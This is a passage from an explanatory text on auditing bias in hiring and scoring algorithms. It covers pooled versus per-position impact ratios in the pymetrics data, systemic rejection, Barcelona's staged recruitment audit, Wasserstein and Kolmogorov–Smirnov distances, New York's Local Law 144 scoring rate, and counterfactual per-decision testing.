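Dividing the shortfall by the number of applications gives the average gap. For Black applicants at the flagged positions, it is 11,513 / 39,986, or about 29 percentage points, five times the pooled gap of 5.8 points. Positions are flagged because their gaps are large, so this average can't be used to estimate the gap at a typical position. For someone applying to one of the flagged positions, though, it is far more informative than the pooled figure.

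The shortfall equals 7.45 percent of all applications from Black people, which is more than the whole pooled gap of 5.8 points, so something must have offset these gaps in the pooled data. At the remaining positions, Black applicants may have done better than White applicants, or they may have applied more often for jobs where the models recommended most people. Some of the offset may also come from measuring the shortfall against the highest group at each flagged position, which was not always White. The published figures do not separate these explanations.

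Pooling by occupation hides most of the problem too. For computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions tested were flagged after correction. Management jobs had a ratio of 0.87, with 5 of 34 positions flagged. Only architecture and engineering failed as a group, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and that result is based on at most ten positions.

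The choice of groups also affects the results. Very few positions had an adverse impact on women (1.75 percent) or men (0.1 percent). But when the researchers combined race and gender, 44 percent of Black women's applications and 35 percent of Black men's went to positions flagged for their group, compared with 26 percent for Black applicants as a whole. Some of that increase comes from the rule itself, which compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate. That highest rate tends to rise as the number of groups grows, which lowers the other groups' ratios.

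### The vendor's side

Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*), so the case for the vendor has to come from earlier work. Researchers at pymetrics had published an analysis of selection rates for many demographic groups and found no differences that would prompt legal scrutiny, but they too pooled all applications. Outside auditors examined pymetrics' source code and concluded, in the *pymetrics audit result whitepaper*, that the company carried out its adverse-impact testing as claimed and that the resulting models met the four-fifths rule on gender and race.

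Both that audit and the new study could be right. A developer can test a model only on the people it has data for. If the people who later apply for a particular job differ from those people, a model that passed during development can fail in use. The sample of positions also matters. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith that earlier studies covered far fewer positions, some of them overseas (*Q&A*, 2026).

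Players never give their name, race or gender in the games. Bana guesses that their behaviour acts as a proxy for race. Her example is a balloon-popping game that measures appetite for risk, which may differ in someone who has known poverty. She also suspects that models trained to pick out people like a firm's current staff reproduce the make-up of that staff. She stressed that the paper contains no causal evidence for either idea.

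### What the pymetrics data leave open

The records end in 2022, and Harver acquired pymetrics in August of that year, so the figures may not describe what Harver sells today. Other vendors screen CVs or videos, and their tools could behave quite differently.

Most applicants did not state their race, either because they gave no answer or because their employer did not let pymetrics ask. Together with those who chose another category, they make up the roughly 62 percent of applicants missing from the four groups in the table. Bommasani and colleagues reasonably expect their totals to be too low, since they could not count affected applicants who left the question blank and had to drop positions with too few answers. The impact ratios, however, could be too high or too low if people who state their race tend to score differently from people of the same race who do not.

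The researchers also applied the standard cut-off of 0.5 everywhere, on the vendor's advice, but not all clients used it. Some saw a three-colour rating and others saw five tiers. An employer that interviewed only the top tier was in effect using a higher cut-off, so its impact ratio could have been quite different.

Nobody outside the employers knows who got the jobs, or whether the rejected applicants would have done them well. A low impact ratio also does not prove that an employer broke the law, since American law allows a practice with an adverse impact if it is job-related and necessary for the business. Only 16 percent of applicants gave the United States as their country, and the most common city was London, so for many positions the four-fifths rule is a benchmark rather than a legal standard. The claim in Stanford HAI's summary that these tools "increase racial bias" goes further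 than the evidence, because the study has no record of how the same employers would have chosen without them.

### People whom every model rejects

Analysing each job separately can miss people who apply for several jobs and are rejected from all of them. This could happen even if every position had identical selection rates for all groups. To find these people, the auditor has to use the applicant as the unit of analysis and track each one across employers. Few auditors can do this, but pymetrics gave each applicant a permanent ID.

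Bommasani and colleagues use "systemic rejection" for people who get no recommendation from any position they apply to. Some of this would happen by luck. If the positions decide independently and position j has selection rate s_j, the chance of failing at all k of them is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k).

If two jobs each rejected 40 percent of applicants independently, 16 percent of the people who applied to both would be rejected from both. If the two jobs used the same model, the figure would be 40 percent, because both applications would always get the same result.

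Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8 percent of applicants, about 3 percent would have got none. Among the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent (only about 21 people) got none, where the same rough calculation predicts almost nobody. The study's baseline uses each position's actual selection rate, and the observed figure was significantly higher than this baseline at every number of applications.

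One reason is that employers sometimes shared a model. The team found 42 models in use at more than one company, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same one. More often, different models scored the same game results, because an applicant cannot replay the games for 330 days. Models that give similar weight to those results will produce similar decisions.

It is harder to tell whether a shared vendor is to blame. Independent employers who judged well would also agree to some extent, because some people are better suited to most of the jobs they apply for. Bommasani and colleagues accept that, without a measure of applicant quality, they cannot tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done well. For comparison, they used an experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies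 between 2019 and 2021. The rejection rates in that experiment were close to those expected if the companies had decided independently. Among fictitious people with four applications, 28.9 percent heard back from nobody, compared with an expected 33.3 percent.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in merit that would lead real employers to agree. They also generally did not send the same CV to several employers, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat CVs as one person's if the name and certain other details matched. The excess systemic rejection at pymetrics is well established, but the experiment cannot show how much of it comes from shared software.

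The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939. Each of these applicants was recommended by at least 52 models. Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated people who applied only to positions linked to their own by shared applicants. These people would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

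### Barcelona's employment agency

Even a single vacancy can be too coarse a unit, because hiring usually happens in stages. When the same people pass through several stages, the impact ratio for the whole process is the product of the ratios at each stage. Three stages with a ratio of 0.9 each would all pass the four-fifths rule, but together they give 0.73, which fails. A stage with a ratio of 0.7 can also be offset by a later one that favours the same group at 1.3, which gives an overall ratio of 0.91.

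In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the stages of a public recruitment service. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers with a commercial search platform called TalentClue. An employer submits a vacancy, and an agency analyst turns it into keywords and filters. The platform returns matching profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice. The records cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

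From beginning to end, the process appeared fair to women. They made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those shares correspond to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlisting stage looked different once Galdón-Clavell divided it by the kind of job:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
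|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were as likely as men to be shortlisted for the worst-paid jobs but less likely for the others. The gaps also varied by sector. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27 percent of the matched candidates and 14.6 percent of the shortlist, which implies that analysts shortlisted them at less than half the rate of men. Women's share also fell significantly in metalworking, energy and logistics. It rose in healthcare and did not change significantly in the other fifteen sectors.

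Some of the difference arose before shortlisting. Vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for those matched to men. The gap persisted within 15 of the 20 sectors and was significant in 12, so women looking in lower-paying sectors does not seem to explain all of it.

Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because analysts decide which vacancies to match people with. Other explanations remain possible, since the data contain nothing about skills or experience and the agency keeps no record of the keywords that analysts chose. Candidates with degrees reached the shortlist about 40 percent less often than those with only a high-school education, and most of the graduates were women. A habit of passing over people who seem overqualified could account for part of the gender gap. The audit cannot separate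 the software's share of the gap from the analysts'.

The tests treat every pairing as independent, although one person can appear in many, so the published p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are. About a quarter of the records do not include gender. The reassuring figure for hires is also uncertain, because the agency does not systematically collect data on what happens after it sends an employer the shortlist.

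Auditors can also pool data across years, but this hides changes over time. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a five-year average overstates the current gap and understates the original one. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18 to 9 percent over the same period. Halving both groups' rates would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so the lower overall rate doesn't fully explain the narrowing.

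All of these comparisons missed people aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6 percent of Barcelona's labour force but are almost entirely absent from the records. They may never have registered, or somebody may have removed them when preparing the data. An impact ratio compares only people in the records, so no way of dividing those records would have revealed the gap. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the records with the official labour force survey.

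### Hidden subgroups in face analysis

The same problem arises when the outcome is accuracy. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) trained image models on three public datasets to classify faces as male or female. To find the people the models failed on, they sorted the test images by traits such as race and age, by conditions such as lighting and image quality, and then by combinations of the two. They left out combinations with too few images and ranked the rest by accuracy.

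On the UTKFace dataset, one model's accuracy was 92.34 percent overall, 86.59 percent under the worst single condition, bright lighting, and 65.91 percent in the worst combination of traits and conditions. Guessing would get about half right. On the other two datasets, the same model's accuracy in the worst combination was 21 and 7.5 points below its overall accuracy.

Aslam and colleagues do not report the accuracy for the worst demographic group on its own, so it is unclear how much of the drop an ordinary audit by race and age would have found. They also do not state the minimum subgroup size. An accuracy of 65.91 percent matches 29 correct answers out of 44 (or 58 out of 88, and so on), which suggests that the worst subgroup may have been small. If it had 44 images, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. A subgroup with a true accuracy of 92 percent would almost never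 score that low by chance, so the weakness is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The lowest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too low, because it is often the lowest partly by chance.

### The cost of small units

The main objection to dividing data finely is that each unit has fewer people, and small units produce extreme ratios by chance. If a job has 20 White and 10 Black applicants and the model recommends 58 percent of each group in the long run, the impact ratio for Black applicants will still fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. An auditor who checked a thousand such jobs and reported every low ratio would wrongly flag about 240 of them as biased.

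Bommasani and colleagues addressed this objection by requiring statistical significance as well as a low ratio. They then corrected for the number of tests, which reduced the number of positions flagged for Black applicants from 136 to 82. They add that the uncorrected count may matter just as much for enforcement, since an agency can choose to investigate particular employers. One weakness in these safeguards is that the z-test assumes the auditor picked the two groups in advance. Here the comparison group is whichever did best at that position, perhaps partly by luck.

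Strict tests create the opposite error, and an auditor using them would miss most real discrimination at small employers. With groups of 20 and 10 applicants, the gap has to reach about 38 percentage points to count as significant. A position may therefore go unflagged just because it had too few applicants. An auditor should report how many units were too small to test and how large a gap the tests could have detected in the others.

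Galdón-Clavell used a different test for small groups, left out combinations that were too small, and labelled some results as indicative only. The agency shortlisted 3.5 percent of non-binary candidates, compared with 11.9 percent of men. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the figure for non-binary candidates rests on 285 records, of which about ten led to a shortlist, so a few different decisions would have changed the ratio between the two rates a great deal.

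An auditor can also compare the groups within each job and then add up the results. The auditor calculates how many Black applicants would have got a recommendation at each job's overall rate, then compares the total with the actual number. In the example at the start of this section, the expected numbers are 53.3 at job 1 and 113.3 at job 2, or 166.7 in all, and the actual total is 160. This method uses all the data, including jobs too small to test alone, and its result is not distorted when one group applies mainly for the jobs that are easier to get. But gaps in opposite directions still cancel. In the example, the surplus at job 2 partly offsets the shortfall of 13.3 at job 1, leaving an overall shortfall of 6.7, so the auditor still needs separate figures for each job large enough to test alone.

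Pooling makes sense when the units are parts of one process. If a retailer uses the same model and cut-off to hire cashiers for forty shops, an auditor can pool the applicants from all forty, as long as the shops do not differ much in how many people they accept. The 1,746 positions at pymetrics used only 555 models, so a breakdown by model would give larger samples than a breakdown by position and let the vendor see which models to repair.

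## Comparing the full spread of scores between groups

An auditor who has a system's scores as well as its decisions can compare the full distribution of scores between two groups. The usual tool is a distance, a single number that is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

### Two groups with the same average

In this invented example, a system gives 100 people from each of two groups a score between 0 and 1, and selects everyone who scores above 0.5.

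| Score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in group A | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| People in group B | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Both groups have an average score of 0.50 and a selection rate of 50 percent, so the impact ratio is 1. But if an employer with fewer vacancies raises the cut-off to 0.58, it will still select 50 percent of group A and nobody from group B. An employer that lowers the cut-off to 0.42 will select all of group B and only half of group A. Group B fails the four-fifths rule at every cut-off from 0.55 to just below 0.9, and group A fails it from 0.4 to just below 0.45.

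### The largest gap and the average gap

The cumulative distribution of a group's scores, written F(t), is the share of the group that scores t or less. If the system selects everyone above t, the group's selection rate is 1 − F(t). The gap between two groups' cumulative distributions at t is therefore the gap in their selection rates at that cut-off.

| Cut-off | Selected from A | Selected from B | Gap | Width of range | Gap × width |
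|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 90% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 to 0.45 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.55 to 0.6 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 10% | 0% | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 1.00 | 0.110 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap in the table:

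KS = max over t of |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| = 0.5

It is the worst selection-rate gap that any single cut-off could produce.

The Wasserstein-1 distance starts from a different idea. Imagine changing the scores in group A until they match those in group B. The distance is the smallest average change per person that achieves this. The cheapest method is to sort both groups and match the lowest scores with the lowest. Ten people move from 0.1 to 0.45, forty from 0.4 to 0.45, forty from 0.6 to 0.55, and ten from 0.9 to 0.55:

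W₁ = (10 × 0.35 + 40 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.35) / 100 = 0.11

This is also the total in the last column of the table, which is the selection-rate gap averaged over all cut-offs between 0 and 1. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, proved that the two figures are always equal. The reasoning takes five steps:

1. Pick a cut-off at random between 0 and 1. If a person's score moves from x to y, the decision about them changes only if the cut-off lies between x and y. The probability of that is |x − y|.
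2. The average change in score is therefore equal to the share of people whose decision changes, averaged over all cut-offs.
3. At any one cut-off, this share must be at least as large as the gap in selection rates, because the changes have to turn group A's rate into group B's.
4. When the lowest scores go with the lowest, the share is no larger than the gap, because everyone who crosses the cut-off crosses it in the same direction. If one person crossed upwards and another downwards, the person who started lower would finish higher, and the sorting rules that out.
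5. The smallest possible average change is therefore exactly the average gap:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt

For scores from 0 to 1, an auditor can report a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.11 as an average selection-rate gap of 11 percentage points across all thresholds. A manager can understand that gap without knowing the calculation. For scores on another scale, such as 0 to 100, the auditor first divides the distance by the length of the scale.

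The two distances can differ greatly. If everyone in one group scored 0.500 and everyone in the other scored 0.501, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would be 1, its maximum, because a cut-off of 0.500 would separate the groups completely. The Wasserstein-1 distance would be only 0.001. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) defines a fairness measure from each distance and from a third, total variation, which depends on how much the groups overlap at each exact score. Total variation is 1 for groups A and B because no member of one shares a score with a member of the other. It would still be 1 if their scores differed by only a thousandth, so it is little use on raw scores unless the auditor first sorts them into bands.

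Large systems can produce more scores than an auditor wants to store. In *Sublinear Algorithms for Estimating Wasserstein and TV Distances*, Basu and Chanda (2025) estimate the Wasserstein distance from a running summary whose size grows roughly with the square root of the number of scores. An auditor can merge summaries from several sources, so a vendor's customers could each submit a summary instead of every score.

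### Which group the gap favours

A distance has no direction. In the lending example from the first section, the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.10, almost the same as here. But there the lender never approves group B at a higher rate than group A, whatever the cut-off, while here each group does worse at some cut-offs. To see the difference, the auditor can compare people at the same rank within their groups and keep the sign:

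| Rank within the group | Score in A | Score in B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.1 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Next 40% | 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Next 40% | 0.6 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Top 10% | 0.9 | 0.55 | +0.35 |

These are signed quantile gaps, where a quantile is the score at a given rank. Their average is zero, which is the difference between the groups' mean scores. Ignoring the signs gives an average of 0.11, which is the Wasserstein-1 distance. The size of the difference in means can never exceed this distance, and the two are equal only when one group scores at least as high as the other at every rank.

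*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2023) restores the direction by splitting the distance into a part from cut-offs at which a group has the lower selection rate and a part from cut-offs at which it has the higher one. For group B here, each part is 0.055. In the lending example, the whole 0.10 comes from cut-offs at which group B has the lower selection rate.

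Even a signed gap does not show who is harmed. That depends on whether a high score helps or hurts the person scored (it hurts a COMPAS defendant) and on whether the gap changes anyone's outcome at the cut-off in use. Becker and her co-authors, who work for the German credit bureau SCHUFA, call their figures measures of disparity rather than fairness because large disparities can have legitimate explanations. Finding out whether they do requires examining the causes.

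### Which cut-offs to count

The Wasserstein-1 distance gives every cut-off the same weight, even those nobody would use. In *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, Franks and Miroshnikov (2025) let the analyst give more weight to likely cut-offs. Both work at the American lender Discover, where developers often build a model before anyone has decided how to use it. The choice of weights can change the result. For groups A and B, the average gap is 30 points if the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.55 and 0.65, but zero if it will be between 0.45 and 0.55. Equal weights also give very high cut-offs little influence, so rare and extreme results need separate measures.

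Another weakness, described by Becker and her co-authors, is that a company can shrink the Wasserstein-1 distance without changing how anyone is treated. Suppose it replaces the six scores in the example, in order, with 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96. Everyone keeps their rank, so an employer filling 50 places with the highest scorers will still take 50 people from group A and none from group B. But the Wasserstein-1 distance falls from 0.11 to 0.012. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance stays at 0.5 because it depends only on the order of the scores.

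They solve this by setting the cut-off at each person's score in turn and averaging the resulting gaps. For groups A and B this gives 0.25, both before and after the rescaling. This is higher than 0.11 because the cut-offs that produce a 50-point gap cover only a tenth of the scale, but 90 of the 200 people have scores at those cut-offs. The rank-based version suits a system that fills a fixed number of places from the top. The ordinary version is better when the score itself matters, for example when a lender uses it to set an interest rate.

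### Comparing people with similar qualifications

A distance between two groups' scores may reflect a real difference in merit. If the auditor knows who was actually qualified, they can compare the groups' scores separately for qualified and unqualified people.

Suppose that in both groups the people scoring above 0.5 are qualified and the rest are not. Qualified people average 0.66 in group A and 0.55 in group B. The distance between the groups is again 0.11, but now all of it disadvantages group B. Unqualified people average 0.34 in group A and 0.45 in group B, so the distance is also 0.11 but favours group B. The average scores of qualified and unqualified people therefore differ by 0.32 in group A and by only 0.10 in group B. The system makes no mistakes at a cut-off of 0.5, but raising the cut-off to 0.58 makes it reject every qualified person in group B.

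Suppose instead that the scores are calibrated, so that 10 percent of the people at 0.1 are qualified, 40 percent of those at 0.4, and so on. Each score then means the same chance of being qualified in both groups, yet the distance among qualified people is 0.12, almost unchanged. Group A's wider spread could mean that its members really differ more in their chances of being qualified, or that the system has better information about them, such as longer credit histories. The distance does not distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

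A small overall distance can also hide differences between comparable people, just as equal selection rates can. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and a system gives 0.8 to qualified people and 0.2 to unqualified people in group A, but does the reverse in group B. The two groups have identical overall distributions, so any distance between them is zero, but the Wasserstein-1 distance between their qualified members is 0.6. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) reports a milder version of this problem in experiments, where methods designed to equalise overall distributions did not necessarily equalise them among comparable people. *findr* (2026), a method for building credit-scoring models, penalises differences in scores during training and lets the developer choose whether to compare whole groups or only people with the same true outcome.

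### New York's scoring rate

New York City's Local Law 144 has a separate calculation for hiring tools that give scores. ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* reproduces the definition. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then calculates

impact ratio = group's scoring rate ÷ highest group's scoring rate.

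Audits may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. In the example, the two middle scores among the 200 people are 0.45 and 0.55, so the median is 0.50. Half of each group scores above it, and the impact ratio is 1.00. An employer could publish that ratio and then interview only people who score above 0.58. Under NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the employer's published summary must also include the scoring rates and the number of applicants, but those figures would not show how the groups differ above 0.58.

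Ties at the median are another problem, because many tools use coarse scales. Suppose a model rates 100 people in each of two groups from 1 to 5. In the first group, 20 people get a 5, 70 get a 4 and 10 get a 3, while in the second, 10 get a 5, 70 get a 4 and 20 get a 3. The median is 4, and the scoring rates count only people above it, so they are 20 and 10 percent, a ratio of 0.5. Counting people at the median as well would make the rates 90 and 80 percent and the ratio 0.89.

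Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) criticised both this measure and the city's first proposal in *Local Law 144*. The first proposal compared mean scores and would also give the example a ratio of 1.00. They worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells audits under this law, so they had a commercial interest in what it requires. But their mathematical point is easy to verify. If two groups' scores follow bell curves centred on 50, both of the city's measures give a perfect ratio however much the spreads differ.

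One proposed method plots the impact ratio against the share of candidates rejected, from 0 to 100 percent. An auditor can summarise the curve by its average height or by the share of it at or above 0.8.

They also had data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score people from 0 to 100 and selected those above 50. Checking each model for gender and for ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the median and the company's real cut-off led to the same verdicts under the four-fifths rule. In the other four, all about ethnicity, they disagreed on at least one group:

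| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off | Ratio of mean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.86 |
| Model 2, Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.93 |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Testing at the median missed a failure in three cases and gave a false alarm in one. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because only model 5 clearly passes at the median and fails in use. For model 1 the ratios differ by little more than 0.01, and model 3 had already failed at the median because of its ratio for Black candidates. The paper also gives no margins of error. Its strongest result is that the ratio of means, used in the abandoned proposal, stayed above 0.8 for every group in all four cases.

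The best measure for this company was the selection rate at its real cut-off, and Filippi and his co-authors agree that an auditor who knows the cut-off should use it. They recommend whole-distribution measures when the cut-off is unknown or does not exist, but the city kept the median.

### Medical decisions with less information

In *mFARM*, Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) applied distribution measures to language models making medical decisions. Using real hospital records, they asked four small open models whether an emergency patient needed immediate treatment and whether an inpatient should get opioid painkillers. They wrote each case in 13 versions, one that left out race and gender and one for each combination of four races and three genders. They recorded each model's probability of answering "yes".

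They turned each measure into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means no statistically significant difference. One used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between each group's probabilities and those for the neutral version. Another compared variances to check whether a model's answers were more spread out for some groups. The researchers repeated the tests with less information, down to only the patient's main complaint and age.

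| Model | KS score, full records | KS score, least information | Variance score, full records | Variance score, least information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLlama | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Qwen | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Mistral | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| BioMistral | 0.82 and 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The full-record scores apply to both tasks, except that BioMistral's KS score was 0.82 for emergency cases. The paper does not state which task the low-information scores come from.

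With full records, the distribution measures added almost nothing. A simpler measure of average differences was more sensitive and scored between 0.27 and 0.77 for every model and task. It compares answers for the same patient under different labels, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ignores which answers belong to the same patient. But the simpler measure is based on how often the probability moved in one direction, not how far, so very small shifts could produce a low score.

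When the models had little information, the KS scores fell sharply for all four. This may not be evidence of bias between groups, because the measure compares each group only with the neutral version. A model that reacted in the same way to any mention of race and gender would also get a low score. The variance score also compares the groups with each other. The neutral comparison alone could not bring that score below 0.5, and BioLlama scored 0.36, so its answers must have varied more for some groups than for others.

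Adappanavar and colleagues also use an invented example to show that traditional measures miss such problems. A model gives four patients in one group probabilities between 0.68 and 0.72, and four similar patients in another group 0.95, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.50. Both groups average 0.70, but the second has a variance about 200 times as large. The example shows the weakness of comparing averages, but an ordinary audit would have found the problem. If the model selects patients with probabilities above 0.5, it selects everyone in the first group and half of the second, an impact ratio of 0.5.

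### When fairness measures disagree

An auditor who calculates several measures may get conflicting results. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tried to measure this conflict with an index that is zero when all measures agree. The index combines how differently the measures score each group with how differently they rank the groups. It was between 1.10 and 1.14 for FaceNet, a model that judges whether two photographs show the same person, and between 0.99 and 1.05 for a second model, ArcFace. Alsayed concluded that measures conflict too much for any single one to be reliable.

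The index does not support such a strong conclusion. Alsayed's results at one cut-off are:

| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

All three measures rank the groups in the same order, with A best and D worst. The published formula still gives this table an index of about 0.91, because higher is better for accuracy but worse for error rates, and the formula doesn't reverse either one. Replacing accuracy with the overall error rate lowers the index to about 0.02, so much of the reported conflict may come from how the index is built.

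Alsayed also grouped people by the first letter of their names rather than by a demographic trait, which is enough to study how measures behave but not to learn about bias. The study defines the Wasserstein distance but leaves it out of the index because it has a different scale, so the results cannot show whether distribution measures conflict with decision-level ones.

The study shows one real conflict between fairness measures. At high cut-offs, the gap between groups in false positive rates shrank towards zero, while the gap in false negative rates grew towards 1. A strict system therefore accepts almost no false matches from any group but may turn away far more genuine ones from some groups than others. An auditor has to decide which error matters more to the people affected, because this can't be determined from an index.

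### Systems that judge nobody competently

A system that gives everyone a score of 0.5 has a distance of zero between any two groups, even when only equally qualified people are compared. A system that assigns scores at random would also come close to zero in a large sample. These systems don't discriminate between groups, but they are useless for choosing between applicants.

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) looked for this problem in free chatbots by giving 13 versions of eight products fictitious résumés for three jobs, changing only the name and email address. The fast version of xAI's Grok appeared to be the most neutral. For two of the three résumés, its average rating for every race and gender was the same as for a copy without a name. For the third, the difference was less than five points out of 100.

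Webster then submitted the résumés for the wrong jobs. For a post in human resources, Grok gave 92 to a human resources manager, 92 to a call-centre manager and 89 to a finance manager. The fast version of ChatGPT gave them 83, 61 and 24. Whether a résumé matched the job explained none of the variation in Grok's ratings and about 79 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's.

This test used only three résumés, and companies have since replaced these 2025 models. Grok did rate the three résumés differently when each was submitted for its intended job. Still, its equal ratings for different names are weak evidence of fairness, because it also gave equal ratings to different careers.

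The medical models had a similar problem. Before further training, they often gave the same answer to almost every patient. On emergency cases, Mistral had the best overall fairness score of the four, 0.92, but was right only 51 percent of the time on a test where half the correct answers were "yes". After further training, its accuracy rose to 73 percent and its fairness score fell to 0.68. On the opioid task, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 50 to 85 percent and the fairness score from 0.71 to 0.90. Greater accuracy does not always reduce fairness, but a fairness score from a model that is about as accurate as chance is a poor guide to how it will treat people once it performs well.

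An auditor can use the same distance to test how well a system distinguishes qualified from unqualified people within each group. Counting people above 0.5 as qualified gave a distance of 0.32 for group A and 0.10 for group B. A system that gives everyone 0.5 has a distance of zero in both groups. If nobody knows who was qualified, the auditor can submit applications that plainly don't fit the job, as Webster did, and check whether scores fall equally far in every group.

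## Checking whether a score difference changes anyone's outcome

A difference in scores between two groups may harm nobody. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, and a screening tool gives the same résumé 0.9 under one name and 0.8 under another. Both applicants get an interview, and if the employer then deletes the scores, the gap of 0.1 harms neither of them. But a gap of 0.01 can keep someone from getting a job if one score falls above the cut-off and the other below. An auditor who finds a gap in scores therefore still has to check whose outcomes it changes.

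### Re-scoring one applicant at a time

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a direct test, which amounts to a paired test on each real case:

1. Sort the inputs into merit features, such as education, and protected features, such as sex, race, age or close stand-ins for them.
2. Score the applicant as usual.
3. Replace the protected features with those of the privileged group, leave the merit features alone, and score the applicant again.
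4. Subtract the new score from the original one. The result, Δ, is the number of points that the protected features added or took away.
5. Flag the case if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

An applicant counts as harmed if the system rejected them but would have advanced them after the swap. The test requires two queries per person and no access to the model's inner workings.

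Barach had no commercial hiring system to test, so the results come from simple models trained on two public datasets. In Adult, a dataset of census records, earning more than $50,000 stood in for advancing to the next stage of hiring. The model advanced women at 0.078 times the rate of men. The swap changed 8.0 percent of its 14,653 test decisions, but only 0.9 percent (about 130 people) changed from rejection to advancement. In the 92 percent of decisions that stayed the same, the protected features may still have moved the score.

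Most of the changed decisions went the other way, from advancing people to rejecting them after the swap. This is odd because the swap is supposed to give everyone the more favourable values. Age may explain it. Barach lists people aged 40 and over as disadvantaged, but they tend to earn more, so a model trained on income would probably favour them.

Barach also wanted to rank decisions so that human reviewers could start with the most suspicious. The table shows how well four signals picked out the decisions that the swap changed, in either direction. Each figure is the probability that the signal ranks a changed decision above an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

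| Signal | Result on Adult |
|---|---|
| Size of Δ | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the cut-off | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected features' share of all influence on the score | 0.265 |

An earlier version of the method ranked people by how large a share of the influence on their scores came from protected features. This was much worse than guessing at whose result would change, and reviewers who followed the ranking would have started with the wrong people. Protected features can dominate the score of someone who has no chance of advancing, while a small effect is enough to change the result for someone near the cut-off.

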